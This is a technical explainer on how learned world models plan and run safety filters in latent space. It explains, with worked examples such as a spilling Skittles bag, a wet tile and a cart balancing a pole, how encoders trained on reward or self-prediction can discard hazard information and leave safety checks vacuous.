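# When a learned world model cannot tell safe states from dangerous ones: planning and safety checks in latent spaces

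## How planning and safety checks work inside a learned model

A world model is a learned program that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change in response to the agent's actions. Robots use world models to predict the results of actions before carrying them out. Predicting every pixel of the next camera image is slow, and most of the pixels don't matter, so many recent world models predict a compressed description called the latent. The latent is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. Engineers run the robot's planning on latents, and increasingly its safety checks as well. Working with latents is fast and can handle dangers, such as spilling, that nobody knows how to write down as equations. But if the compression gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same numbers, a planner or safety check that uses only those numbers cannot tell them apart.

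### From the table to the latent

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles from a table.

The *state* is the true condition of everything involved, including where each sweet lies, how stiff the bag is, which way its mouth points, and how fast the gripper is moving. Safety is a property of the state and depends on whether sweets fall out. The robot cannot access the state and has only an *observation*: two color images, one from a camera beside the table and one from a camera on the wrist, and readings from the arm's joints.

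The *encoder* is the network that turns the observation into a *latent*. The Skittles robot used DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that divides an image into 256 patches and produces 384 numbers for each. Other encoders compress the image much more. The one trained from scratch in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image to 192 numbers.

The last piece is the *latent dynamics*, a second network that predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action. Training needs only recordings of a robot moving. The encoder computes the actual next latent from the next recorded image, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual latents, called the model error. The network can forecast many steps ahead by using each prediction as its next input, but errors accumulate over those steps.

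One image can't show speed, so many models take several recent latents as input. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested *DINO-WM*, the world model behind the Skittles robot, on a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The agent succeeded in 76 percent of attempts with one frame of history and 92 percent with three.

Researchers compress images heavily mostly to make planning faster. Zhou and colleagues needed 53 seconds on one graphics card to compute a single plan. Maes and colleagues represent each image with roughly 200 times fewer pieces and plan up to 48 times faster. Such gains encourage researchers to keep making latents smaller, but each number they remove may take important information with it.

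### How a planner picks actions

The planner starts from a picture of the goal, say the bag held in the air. The encoder turns that picture into a goal latent. The cost of a sequence of actions is then the squared distance between the latent that the model predicts at the end of the sequence and the goal latent:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

Here ẑ_H is the predicted latent after H steps. Planning means searching for a sequence with a low cost, and the usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method, which de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, set out for a general audience of engineers. With the settings of Maes and colleagues it goes like this:

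1. Sample 300 action sequences at random from a bell curve centered on zero.
2. Run each sequence through the latent dynamics and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences, known as the elites, and discard the rest.
4. Refit the bell curve, so that its mean and spread match those of the elites, and go back to step 1.

After up to 30 rounds, the curve has narrowed around a low-cost region, and its mean becomes the plan. By then the planner has compared up to 9,000 possible futures without moving the arm. The method can settle on a plan that is decent but not the best, and it struggles when it must choose many actions at once. It still tends to beat gradient descent, which follows the slope of the cost downhill. In a maze task, Zhou and colleagues got 80 percent success with the cross-entropy method and 22 percent with gradient descent, and *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026)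 describes the same preference across navigation and contact-heavy manipulation.

The robot then carries out some of the plan, takes a new picture and plans again. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) explains that new observations correct for the model's prediction errors. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) executes only the first action before replanning, while Maes and colleagues execute all five predicted steps, which amount to 25 small movements. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, replanning raised the success rate from 80 to 98 percent in the maze and from 74 to 96 percent in a task where the agent must find a door in a wall.

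Replanning corrects only errors that show up in the next latent. If the encoder leaves a hazard out of the latent for one image, it will most likely leave it out of the next one too, and then repeated replanning won't reveal the hazard.

The cost formula also has no term for danger. A plan that yanks the bag up by its bottom scores well as long as the final latent resembles the goal. A search through thousands of candidates also tends to find plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them, a problem known as model exploitation. Both problems are reasons to add a separate safety check.

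### The latent safety filter

A safety filter sits between the planner (or a human operator) and the motors. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines it as a filter that monitors the system continuously and changes a proposed action only when that action would compromise future safety. Nakamura and colleagues built one that works entirely on latents, in three stages.

They first recorded 1,300 runs of the arm: 1,000 of random motion, 150 in which it picked up the bag cleanly, and 150 in which it spilled. They then labeled the images that showed a failure by hand and trained a small classifier network, ℓ(z), to output a number, the margin, that is positive for safe latents and negative for failures.

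The classifier alone is too late. By the time it turns negative, the sweets are on the table. What the filter needs is a warning at the moment when a spill has become unavoidable, and this is the job of the safety value V, which satisfies a fixed-point equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a)) }

Here f(z, a) is the latent that the model predicts after action a. The equation sets V, the value of a latent, to the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next latent if the robot takes the best available action. Because the next value obeys the same equation, V is the worst margin the robot will ever encounter if it always takes the best available action. Suppose the margin now is 0.6 and the best action leads to a latent with value 0.2. Then V is 0.2. If every action leads to a latent with value −0.3 or lower, V is at most −0.3, even if nothing has spilled yet.

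In a simulated version with a green block wedged between two red ones, the classifier flagged a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over. The safety value had already gone negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Nobody can solve this equation exactly for latents with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nakamura and colleagues approximated it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error, with all the trials taking place inside the world model. To make the learning converge they used a slightly altered equation,

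V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a)) }

with γ a constant below 1. The same training produces a fallback policy, which picks the action that keeps V highest. No further real sweets have to hit the floor.

At run time, the filter checks the proposed action 15 times a second by predicting the next latent and looking up that latent's value. If the value exceeds a threshold (0.3 on the real robot), the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

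To test the filter on hardware, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy. They taught a robot to lift the bag by its closed end, using 100 demonstrations in which they had secretly sealed the bag from the inside, so the robot learned a motion that spills any open bag. Counting only runs in which the robot had grasped the bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs (73.4 percent) without the filter and 4 of 15 (26.4 percent) with it. Three of those four spills lost a single sweet each. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, spilled one sweet across all its runs with the filter and one without it, so the filter did not interfere with good behavior.

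Fifteen runs per policy is not many, but the gap is wide, and a simulated test gave a similar result. In the simulation, a car had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The image-based filter kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting points, compared with 246 for a filter with access to the true state. So when the hazard is clearly visible and the training data cover the relevant situations, a filter that works from latents is almost as safe as one that uses the true state.

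Even if the equation were solved perfectly, the filter would guarantee only that the robot makes its best effort to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. Problems arise when that representation differs from what is actually on the table.

### Fibers, certificates, barriers and thresholds

Four terms make the gap precise.

A *fiber* is the set of all true states that map to the same latent. If an open bag and a sealed one look alike to both cameras, they lie in the same fiber. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call a fiber contaminated for an action when the action is safe in some of its states and unsafe in others. Here, the fiber is contaminated for lifting the bag by its closed end, which is safe if the bag is sealed and unsafe if it is open. A filter that reads only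 the latent and the action must give the same answer for both bags, so it will be wrong about one of them, however good its classifier is.

A *certificate* is a function φ of the latent that never overstates true safety. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) expresses this condition as φ(z) ≤ h(x) for every state x that the system can reach, where z is the latent of x and h(x) measures how safe x is. Suppose h is the distance in centimeters from the nearest sweet to the mouth of the bag. If the true distance is 3, φ can be 1 but not 4. Since φ has the same value for all states that share a latent (a fiber), that value can be no higher than h at the least safe reachable state in the fiber.

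A *barrier function* φ adds a condition on motion. It is non-negative on the safe region, and it may fall only at a limited rate: dφ/dt ≥ −αφ for some fixed α. Suppose φ is a gripper's distance from a shelf and α is 1 per second. The gripper may approach at up to 10 centimeters per second when it is 10 centimeters away, at up to 1 centimeter per second when it is 1 centimeter away, and not at all when the distance is zero, so it never crosses the boundary. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) uses "barrier function" and "certificate" as synonyms. On a latent, however, a function can meet the rate condition without certifying safety, because it can still overstate how safe the true state is.

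*Conformal calibration* is a way to choose a filter's threshold from data. Suppose the filter gives each action a danger score and refuses scores at or above the threshold. If the threshold is set at the fifth lowest score among 99 unsafe actions that were not used in training, a new unsafe action of the same kind has at most a 5 percent chance of scoring below it. A 5 percent level requires at least 19 examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the technique assumes nothing about the model, which is its main attraction.

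The bound holds even for a very poor classifier, but such a classifier typically meets it by refusing more safe actions. The bound is also an average over draws of the calibration data, and it is no longer guaranteed when new hazards differ in kind from the collected ones.

### Where a hazard can disappear

A hazard has to survive four steps before a filter can act on it, and it can vanish at any of them.

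The information needed to tell safe states from dangerous ones may never reach the sensor. In one experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the hazard is the temperature of a pan of wax. A color camera does not record heat, so most of the information about temperature is missing before the encoder processes the image.

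The encoder may drop details that the images contain. A tear in the rim of the bag could occupy a few pixels of the image and leave no trace in the latent. Training pushes the encoder or the predictor toward latents that are easy to forecast or images that are easy to describe, and neither objective specifically rewards keeping information about tears. The robot can't distinguish this failure from a sensor that never captured the tear, but the remedy differs. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian point out that a second encoder reading the same images can recover what the first one dropped. This doesn't help if the tear was never visible in the images.

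The latent dynamics may mispredict what happens next. Nakamura and colleagues tested their Skittles filter on other bags. It still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags but failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer and more papery. They hypothesize that the encoder placed the M&M's bags close to the familiar Skittles bags, while the latent dynamics, trained only on Skittles, mispredicted their motion. Such errors can also make the filter too cautious. When a simulated car's world model had never encountered a right turn in training, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

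The safety label may also omit a hazard. The classifier learned from pictures of spilled sweets, so it gives a clearly positive margin to crushing the bag or sweeping a glass off the table, because nobody marked those as failures. A standard filter has a fixed set of failures built in, and Nakamura and colleagues would have to recompute the safety value to add another. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user add a failure at run time by supplying an image of it, but someone still has to think of that failure first.

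### Two ways for a check to say nothing

A check is vacuous when its verdict carries no information about the hazard. This can happen in two quite different ways.

A safety check can fail by passing whether or not the hazard is present. If the latent state doesn't encode whether a bag is open, and the classifier labels that state "safe", both the open bag and the sealed one will pass. The check can still look very accurate. If 97 percent of the moments in a dataset are safe, a check that always passes is right 97 percent of the time. Changing the hazard while holding everything else fixed shows whether the check responds to it.

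The other is that the check can certify nothing. A valid certificate has to subtract a margin for model error and another for how much true safety varies within a fiber. Suppose the barrier function never rises above 1, and these margins are 0.2 and 0.9. A latent would need a value of at least 1.1 to count as safe, so the proof covers no situation even if it is flawless. In operation, the same defect appears as a filter that keeps its promised error rate by refusing nearly every action.

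A robot can behave safely even when its safety guarantee covers no latent states. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian trained encoders for a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track of limited length. With 29 encoders that had no special training for safety, the cart stayed on the track in every test run. Yet by their estimate of the two margins, the barrier could not certify any latent states for any of the 29.

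## Models trained to predict reward: a wet floor that costs nothing

What an encoder keeps depends on its training. Many methods train it to keep whatever helps predict *reward*, the number an agent receives at each step for how well it is doing its task, because a planner that maximizes reward needs no other information. But the people who write rewards rarely list every danger, and if they leave one out, the encoder can discard information about it and still predict reward perfectly. The following made-up example shows how this happens and is small enough to check by hand.

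### A robot, a tray of glasses and a wet tile

A robot carries glasses from a kitchen to a dining room. The short route takes 3 steps and crosses a tile that is wet in 10 percent of deliveries. When the tile is wet, the robot wobbles and a glass falls and breaks, but the robot doesn't slow down. The long route takes 5 steps and is always dry. The reward is −1 for each step and 0 after arrival. Its designers forgot to include a penalty for broken glass, so the quickest delivery scores best even if a glass breaks.

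The true state consists of the robot's position, whether the tile is wet, and whether a glass has broken. Suppose the encoder keeps only the position. Each step gives a reward of −1 whether the tile is wet or dry, so the model predicts every reward exactly. The next position depends only on the current position and the action, so the model also predicts every next latent exactly. Since both errors are already zero, more data or longer training won't make the encoder keep the wetness.

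The planner compares −3 with −5 and takes the short route every time. It breaks a glass in 10 percent of deliveries.

Now give a different planner a latent that includes the wetness, along with a rule against crossing wet tiles. It takes the short route in 90 percent of deliveries and the long one in the rest, so its average reward is

0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−5) = −3.2

and it breaks nothing.

This planner earns slightly less reward than the one that breaks glasses, so a benchmark that reports only reward would wrongly rank it lower. Avoiding the wet tile requires both the information and the rule, because a planner whose latent includes the wetness but which maximizes only reward would still cross the tile. Engineers often intend to add the rule later as a safety filter, but the filter cannot apply the rule if the latent omits the wetness.

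### A filter on the merged latent

Suppose the engineers find the broken glass and decide to add a filter. They collect 1,000 logged crossings of the tile, 900 dry and 100 wet, label each one, and train a classifier that takes the latent as input. All 1,000 crossings have the same latent and the same action. The wet and dry states therefore lie in one fiber, which is contaminated for the action of crossing.

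The filter can therefore only accept every crossing, including all 100 hazards, or refuse every crossing, including all 900 safe ones. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because on average it would let through 50 hazards and refuse 450 safe crossings.

A classifier trained to make as few mistakes as possible will output "safe" every time. It is then right 90 percent of the time and catches none of the hazards. Conformal calibration meets its guarantee here, but only by rejecting every crossing. All 1,000 crossings share one score, so if the engineers require that at most 5 percent of hazards get through, the threshold has to reject that score. The robot then always takes the long route, for an average of −5. The same latent can therefore yield either kind of vacuous check, one that accepts every crossing or one that rejects every crossing, depending only on where someone sets the threshold.

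### A correct bound that leaves out the glass

This kind of training has a respectable theory behind it. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, worked out what a model guarantees if it predicts rewards and next latents well. The name refers to the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent's world in terms of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. Training reduces two losses:

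L_R = | R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a) |

L_P = W( φP(·|s, a), P̄(·|φ(s), a) )

Here s is the true state, a the action and φ the encoder. The reward loss L_R is the gap between the real reward R and the reward R̄ the model predicts from the latent. The transition loss L_P uses the Wasserstein distance W to compare the latents that actually follow with those the model predicts. W is the least shifting needed to turn one probability distribution into the other. If nothing is random, L_P is the model error.

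The guarantee concerns *value*, the total reward an agent can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. Write Q for the true value of taking an action in a state and Q̄ for the value computed inside the model. Then, taking the worst case of each loss over all states and actions,

| Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a) | ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ)

where K limits how steeply value can change between nearby latents. With γ = 0.9, K = 2, a reward loss of 0.05 and a transition loss of 0.01, the model's value is off by at most 0.68.

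For the delivery robot, both losses are zero, so the bound is zero and the model's values are exactly right. The robot does collect −3 on the short route. But Q is a sum of rewards, and neither side of the inequality includes broken glass, so the theorem would still hold if the tile were wet every day.

Gelada and colleagues also prove that a model with zero loss never maps two states with different values to the same latent, and they describe such merging as a clear failure case. The wet and dry states have the same value, so merging them doesn't count as a failure. The guarantee also covers only policies that can be written in terms of the latent, which excludes a policy that detours around the wet tile. They defend this restriction by arguing that a policy which treats reward-equivalent states differently is "fundamentally uninteresting". That is reasonable if the goal is to maximize reward,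 but if the glasses also have to arrive unbroken, the restriction excludes the only policy that is both fast and safe.

Real training can't check every state, so the paper also gives a version of the guarantee for losses averaged over the states a policy visits. To compare two states, this version divides the loss by how often the policy visits each of them. For a state visited once in a thousand steps, that multiplies the loss by a thousand. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare hazards, even those that appear in the reward.

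One of the paper's experiments resembles the wet tile example. An agent earned reward for running clockwise around a circular track, and the encoder had to compress a small grayscale image to two numbers. The researchers then drew four identical tracks and placed the agent on one at random. The trained latent recorded where the agent was along its track but almost nothing about which track it was on. The researchers intended this, because the tracks were interchangeable. The training losses would have been the same if one track had been slippery, as long as that didn't affect reward or movement.

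### Two definitions of "the same"

Nobody designed these methods to lose hazards. They follow from careful definitions of when two things are equivalent.

*Bisimulation* treats two states as equivalent, or bisimilar, if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading from each into any given group of bisimilar states. In the video game Asteroids, the rocks vary randomly in color, which has no effect on play, so two screens that differ only in the rocks' color are bisimilar and can be merged without losing anything the player needs. The wet and dry tiles are also bisimilar, because both carry the same one-step penalty and lead to the same next position, so the definition treats wetness as irrelevant, like the rocks' color.

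*Value equivalence* applies to whole models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues define it in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) using the Bellman update, the basic calculation of planning. The update takes a function v that scores states and gives each state a new score: the immediate reward plus γ times the average score of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of scoring functions, if the update gives the same result under both models for every combination of policy and function. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model, so engineers may as well pick the simpler one. Grimm and colleagues count MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and Atari games, as a use of this principle.

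Under this definition, adding a scoring function equal to 1 if a glass has broken and 0 if not would protect the glasses. With γ set to 0.9 and all the glasses still intact, the true update is −1 for crossing a dry tile and −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 for crossing a wet one. A model that ignores wetness has to assume a 10 percent chance of breakage in both cases, so it gives −0.91 for each. Both values are wrong, so the model no longer counts as equivalent.

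Grimm and colleagues prove that adding a policy or function never widens the class of acceptable models, and that enough of them leave only the true model. They also bound how fast the class shrinks. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, if the chosen policies cover every action, the bound on the model's remaining freedom starts at 400 dimensions and falls by 40 with each independent scoring function. It therefore takes ten functions, one per state, to reach zero. A robot's surroundings have vastly more states, so a reward and a handful of value functions leave much of the model unspecified, and the model can omit any hazard they don't capture.

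### When rewards barely vary

So far the merging has been correct by its own standard. Sometimes it goes wrong even for the task.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, studied encoders that turn bisimulation into a distance. The distance between two states is the gap between their rewards under the agent's current policy, plus a discounted distance between the states that follow:

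d(s₁, s₂) = c_R |r₁ − r₂| + c_T W(d)(next states of s₁, next states of s₂)

The constants c_R and c_T, with c_T below 1, set the weight of each part. Training arranges the latents so that their distances match d. The paper proves that d between any two states is at most c_R / (1 − c_T) times the largest reward gap. If all the rewards are equal, that limit is zero, so matching d would put every state at the same latent point.

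An untrained delivery robot is in this position. It wanders around the kitchen, receives a reward of −1 at every step and has never reached the dining room. Because all its rewards are equal, this training pushes the encoder to merge wet floor with dry, and also the kitchen with the corridor. That makes the dining room harder to find, and the rewards stay equal until the robot finds it.

The paper's experiments support the claim that distances between latents are proportional to reward gaps, but the failure they show most clearly is latents growing without limit rather than shrinking to a point. This happened with an earlier method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, in a pole-balancing task where only 1 percent of the usual range of angles earned reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong capped the size of the latents to limit the growth. To counter collapse, they added a bonus for reaching states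 where the model mispredicts the next latent, and an extra training task of inferring the agent's action from two successive latents.

These repairs help with the task, but they wouldn't restore the information that the floor is wet. The position-only model never mispredicts, so the wet tile earns no bonus for prediction error. Knowing that the floor is wet doesn't help predict which way the robot moved, either. The paper says this extra task has the advantage of ignoring whatever the agent can't influence, but that includes whether someone has just mopped the floor.

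Later fixes have the same limit. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distance above compares average rewards. If two states each offer a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chances, but through different actions, both average 0.5. If what follows is also the same, their distance is zero, even though the agent should act differently in them. The paper instead averages the gaps between individual rewards, which gives 0.5 in this example. This change improved performance on simulated robot tasks, but the new measure still compares only rewards, so it puts a wet tile no farther from a dry tile than the dry tile is from itself.

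Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, replace the real reward gap with a gap between random samples from a learned reward predictor, and they force the predictor to keep some spread. They prove that this keeps the expected spread of the latents above zero even where every reward is zero. The latents no longer collapse, but the predictor's noise keeps them apart, and that noise is unrelated to whether the floor is wet.

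Researchers found and studied the collapse because it ruins scores. An encoder that discards only whether the floor is wet still gets the best possible score, so nothing in the usual results would prompt anyone to look for the missing information.

### The case for throwing things away

These methods are still useful because most of a camera image is irrelevant to the task, and an agent that pays attention to all of it learns slowly and fails when the wallpaper changes. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the pedestrians, but not the color of the buildings. A car that ignores that color is more likely to cope in a new city.

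Experiments support this. When Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added irrelevant random numbers to the pole-balancing task, a strong standard method that had solved the original task failed, while their repaired bisimulation method still succeeded. Gelada and colleagues added their two losses to an existing agent and improved its scores on most of 60 Atari games. Training the same agent to reconstruct the screen worked less well, which they attribute to the irrelevant detail that reconstruction forces into the latent. Grimm and colleagues found that value-equivalent models outperformed conventional ones by the widest margins when the models were small. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise identifies the approach's appeal as the freedom to ignore anything unrelated to the task.

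Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on what the representation is used for. Echchahed and Castro list changes in the weather among the variations a good representation should withstand. A car should recognize a truck in the rain, but it should also brake earlier in the rain, and an encoder that has learned to produce the same latent in all weather can't support that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, separate task sufficiency from safety sufficiency because two histories can predict the same reward and still differ in something the agent needs to choose a safe action. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that their method may remove information, "potentially leading to unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios".

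The delivery robot's reward is wrong, and the engineers should subtract something for broken glass. But people often get rewards wrong, and they usually find out afterwards. They can fix the oversight with a new rule or filter only if the latent still includes the wetness. Otherwise they have to retrain the encoder, and until they do, every planner, filter or formal proof that relies on the latent has the same omission.

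### Predicting a safety cost as well

The obvious remedy is to train the model to predict harm as well as reward. Researchers record harm as a second number, called a *cost*. Suppose the cost is 1 when a glass breaks and 0 otherwise. A model that keeps only the position can do no better than predict 0.1 for every crossing, for an average squared error of 0.09. A model that keeps the wetness can reduce the error to zero, so training now favors keeping it.

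Adding a cost predictor works only if its error is also used to train the encoder. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents inside a world model and added a cost predictor for each agent. They write that without it, the latent "has no incentive to encode cost". If engineers freeze the old encoder and train a cost predictor on top, the predictor has the same problem as a classifier that reads a latent in which safe and dangerous states are merged.

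Raising the penalty doesn't fix this. Suppose the planner multiplies predicted cost by a weight β. With the merged latent, the short route totals 3 + 0.1β and the long route totals 5, so the robot always takes the short route when β is below 20 and always takes the long one when β is above 20. With the wetness in the latent, any weight above 2 makes the robot detour only on wet days. An excessive weight can be harmful even when the cost predictions are useful. In Shmueli and Shperberg's simulated StarCraft battles, where losing units counted as cost, agents that gave cost and reward equal weight lost fewer than half as many units as agents that ignored cost, and they won more often. With five times that weight on cost, agents avoided combat and won no battles.

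The best-known system of this kind is SafeDreamer. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, extended DreamerV3, an agent that learns by practicing inside its own latent world model. They trained the latent to reconstruct the observation, predict the reward and predict the cost, with equal weight on each. One variant plans with a modified cross-entropy method. It samples action sequences as before, but first sets aside those whose predicted cost is below a limit, then picks the elites by reward from among these. If too few sequences meet the limit, it picks those with the lowest cost instead. Another variant does no planning at run time and trains a cautious policy inside the model. That variant produced these results:

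| Task | What counts as cost | DreamerV3: reward / cost | SafeDreamer: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | each step in which a wheel skids | 775.1 / 580.1 | 763.1 / 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | hitting barriers and track fences | 32.2 / 56.36 | 25.3 / 0.43 |

In Car-Racing the agent gave up less than 2 percent of its reward and almost stopped skidding. In FormulaOne, safer driving reduced its reward by about a fifth. But SafeDreamer differs from DreamerV3 in both its latent, which has to predict cost, and its policy, which is penalized for cost. DreamerV3 also reconstructs images, so its latent may well have included the skids, and its policy was just not penalized for them. These results don't show whether the improvement came from the latent or the penalty. However, Huang and colleagues found that the image-reconstruction loss and the size of the latent strongly affected how far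 SafeDreamer could reduce cost, which suggests that the information kept in the latent matters.

They wanted zero cost but set the limit at 2.0 for tasks with camera images, because the learned cost model can output a small positive number even for a safe state. With a limit of zero, the planner might have found no acceptable sequence.

Even labeled hazards take time to learn. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cost model for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze recognized only 20 to 30 percent of the hazardous states after 30,000 steps of experience, and needed about 500,000 steps to become competent.

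Like the Skittles classifier, a cost predictor covers only the hazards that someone has labeled. In Car-Racing, the cost counts only skids. *SafeDojo* (2026), a system for training robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions, has a cost predictor that estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. The delivery robot's engineers can label broken glass and retrain, which will push the encoder to keep the wetness of the tile. But if the robot's wheels are also slowly wearing through an electrical cable on the long route, the cost still won't include that damage.

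## Models trained to predict their own latents: instability that disappears

Many recent world models learn only to predict their own next latents, without any reward or cost. This avoids the risk that a hand-written reward omits a hazard such as broken glass, but the training objective still determines what information the encoder keeps. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that an encoder can minimize the usual objective while discarding the information a robot needs to stay upright.

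### Predict the next latent, and keep the latents apart

Researchers call this approach a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. LeWorldModel, with its 192-number latent, is a simple example. Maes and colleagues train its encoder and latent dynamics together on a sum of two terms:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared model error. Minimizing it alone can produce a useless encoder that gives every image the same latent, which makes the next latent trivial to predict. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) trained a model with only this term on a task in which a dot moves between two rooms. The prediction error fell to almost zero, but the model reached the goal in only 28 percent of attempts, compared with 85.5 percent when they included the second term.

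That second term, SIGReg, keeps the latents spread out. It projects a batch of latents Z onto random directions (1,024 in LeWorldModel) and measures how far the values along each direction are from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty is large if all the latents are at one point. Its weight λ is 0.1.

SIGReg controls how the latents are distributed but not what they represent, so a model can satisfy it by encoding anything that varies enough across the recordings. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, using a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. They put a different photograph behind the scene in each recording and left the arm and the cube unchanged. Encoding the photograph satisfies both the prediction term and SIGReg, because a still photograph is easy to predict within a recording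 and different photographs spread the latents out across recordings. LeWorldModel's latents clustered by photograph, and its success rate fell from 74 to 52 percent. Boylan and Hokamp found that random actions succeed 48 percent of the time on the standard version of this task, so the model may have lost most of its advantage over acting randomly.

### What a controller has to be able to detect

Losing the position of a cube makes a robot clumsy. Losing an instability can make it fall over. Consider a made-up cart that carries an upright pole and a hanging lamp. Let u be the lean of the pole, s the swing of the lamp, and a the push on the cart:

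u_{t+1} = 1.2 u_t + a_t

s_{t+1} = 0.5 s_t + a_t

Without pushes, the lean grows by a fifth at each step and the swing halves. Engineers call such independent patterns of motion *modes*. A mode is unstable if the size of its growth factor is greater than 1, stable if it is less than 1, and marginally stable if it is exactly 1. A cart's position is marginally stable, because a cart left a meter off center stays there.

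Suppose the encoder keeps only the swing. The cart starts with a swing of 1 and a lean of 0.1, and nobody pushes it. After 20 steps the latent has shrunk to about a millionth, so a planner whose goal latent is zero has nothing to correct. Meanwhile the lean has grown to 0.1 × 1.2²⁰, or about 3.8.

A better controller wouldn't help. Two carts with the same swing, one with a lean of 0 and the other with a lean of 0.1, have equal latents, so the controller gives both the same push and their next latents are equal too. The pushes cancel out of the difference between the two leans, which grows to 3.8 after 20 steps whatever the controller does, so at least one pole falls. Remembering past latents helps a model work out speed, but it doesn't help here because the two carts have the same latent at every step.

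Lemma 1 of Toso and colleagues generalizes this to any linear system x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t whose latent, apart from a constant, is F x_t. A controller that reads only present and past latents can bring the system to rest if and only if there is no nonzero direction v with

A v = λ v, F v = 0 and |λ| ≥ 1

Here λ is the growth factor of the mode v, not the weight in the training loss. F v = 0 means that the mode does not affect the latent. Engineers call the lemma's condition detectability, and it matters for certificates too.

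The argument with two carts proves that the condition is necessary. The proof of sufficiency uses a controller that runs a simulation alongside the real system and corrects the simulated state whenever the simulated latent differs from the real one. Errors in the modes that the latent omits die out on their own because those modes are stable, so the controller can choose its actions from the simulated state. The lemma assumes that the sensors provide enough information to work out the full state and that the actions can stabilize the system, so any failure comes from the encoder.

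### Both losses at their minimum

Lemma 2 establishes that for some unstable systems and datasets, an encoder can discard every unstable and marginally stable mode and still minimize both training terms. The proof constructs such an encoder, and the cart can illustrate each step:

1. Choose coordinates in which the stable part of the state evolves independently of the unstable part. On the cart, the next swing doesn't depend on the lean.
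2. Keep only the stable part. The next latent then depends only on the current latent and the action, so the latent dynamics can predict it exactly and the first term is zero.
3. Rescale the latent to fit the bell curve. If the swings in the recordings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 0.3, dividing them by 0.3 brings SIGReg to its minimum.

Since both terms are at their minimum, no choice of weight between them rules this encoder out.

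The lemma proves only that the objective permits such an encoder. An encoder that kept only the lean could predict its own latents just as well, and which one training finds depends on the data. Toso and colleagues point out that realistic data favor the stable modes. An operator who keeps a robot from falling records large movements in stable directions and tiny ones in unstable directions, which can make the dangerous directions look unimportant. In Toso and colleagues' two-dimensional test system, with growth factors of 1.25 and 0.85, the starting offsets had a spread of 0.01 along the unstable mode and 0.3 along the stable one. A controller using a one-number latent trained with SIGReg failed to stabilize the system.

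### Reconstructing the actions

The researchers' repair replaces SIGReg with a loss that they call endpoint inverse dynamics. A decoder D receives the first and last latents of a window of H steps and has to reconstruct all the actions in between:

L_action = (1/H) Σ_t ‖ D(z_0, z_H)_t − a_t ‖²

In the cart example, reconstructing a whole sequence of actions can keep more of the state in the latent than reconstructing one action. A latent that keeps only the swing is enough to recover a single push, because a_t = s_{t+1} − 0.5 s_t. But a push of 0.2 followed by 0 changes the final swing by 0.1, and so does a push of 0 followed by 0.1, so the decoder can't distinguish these sequences from the final swing alone. They change the final lean by 0.24 and 0.1 respectively, so the latent has to include the lean to reconstruct both.

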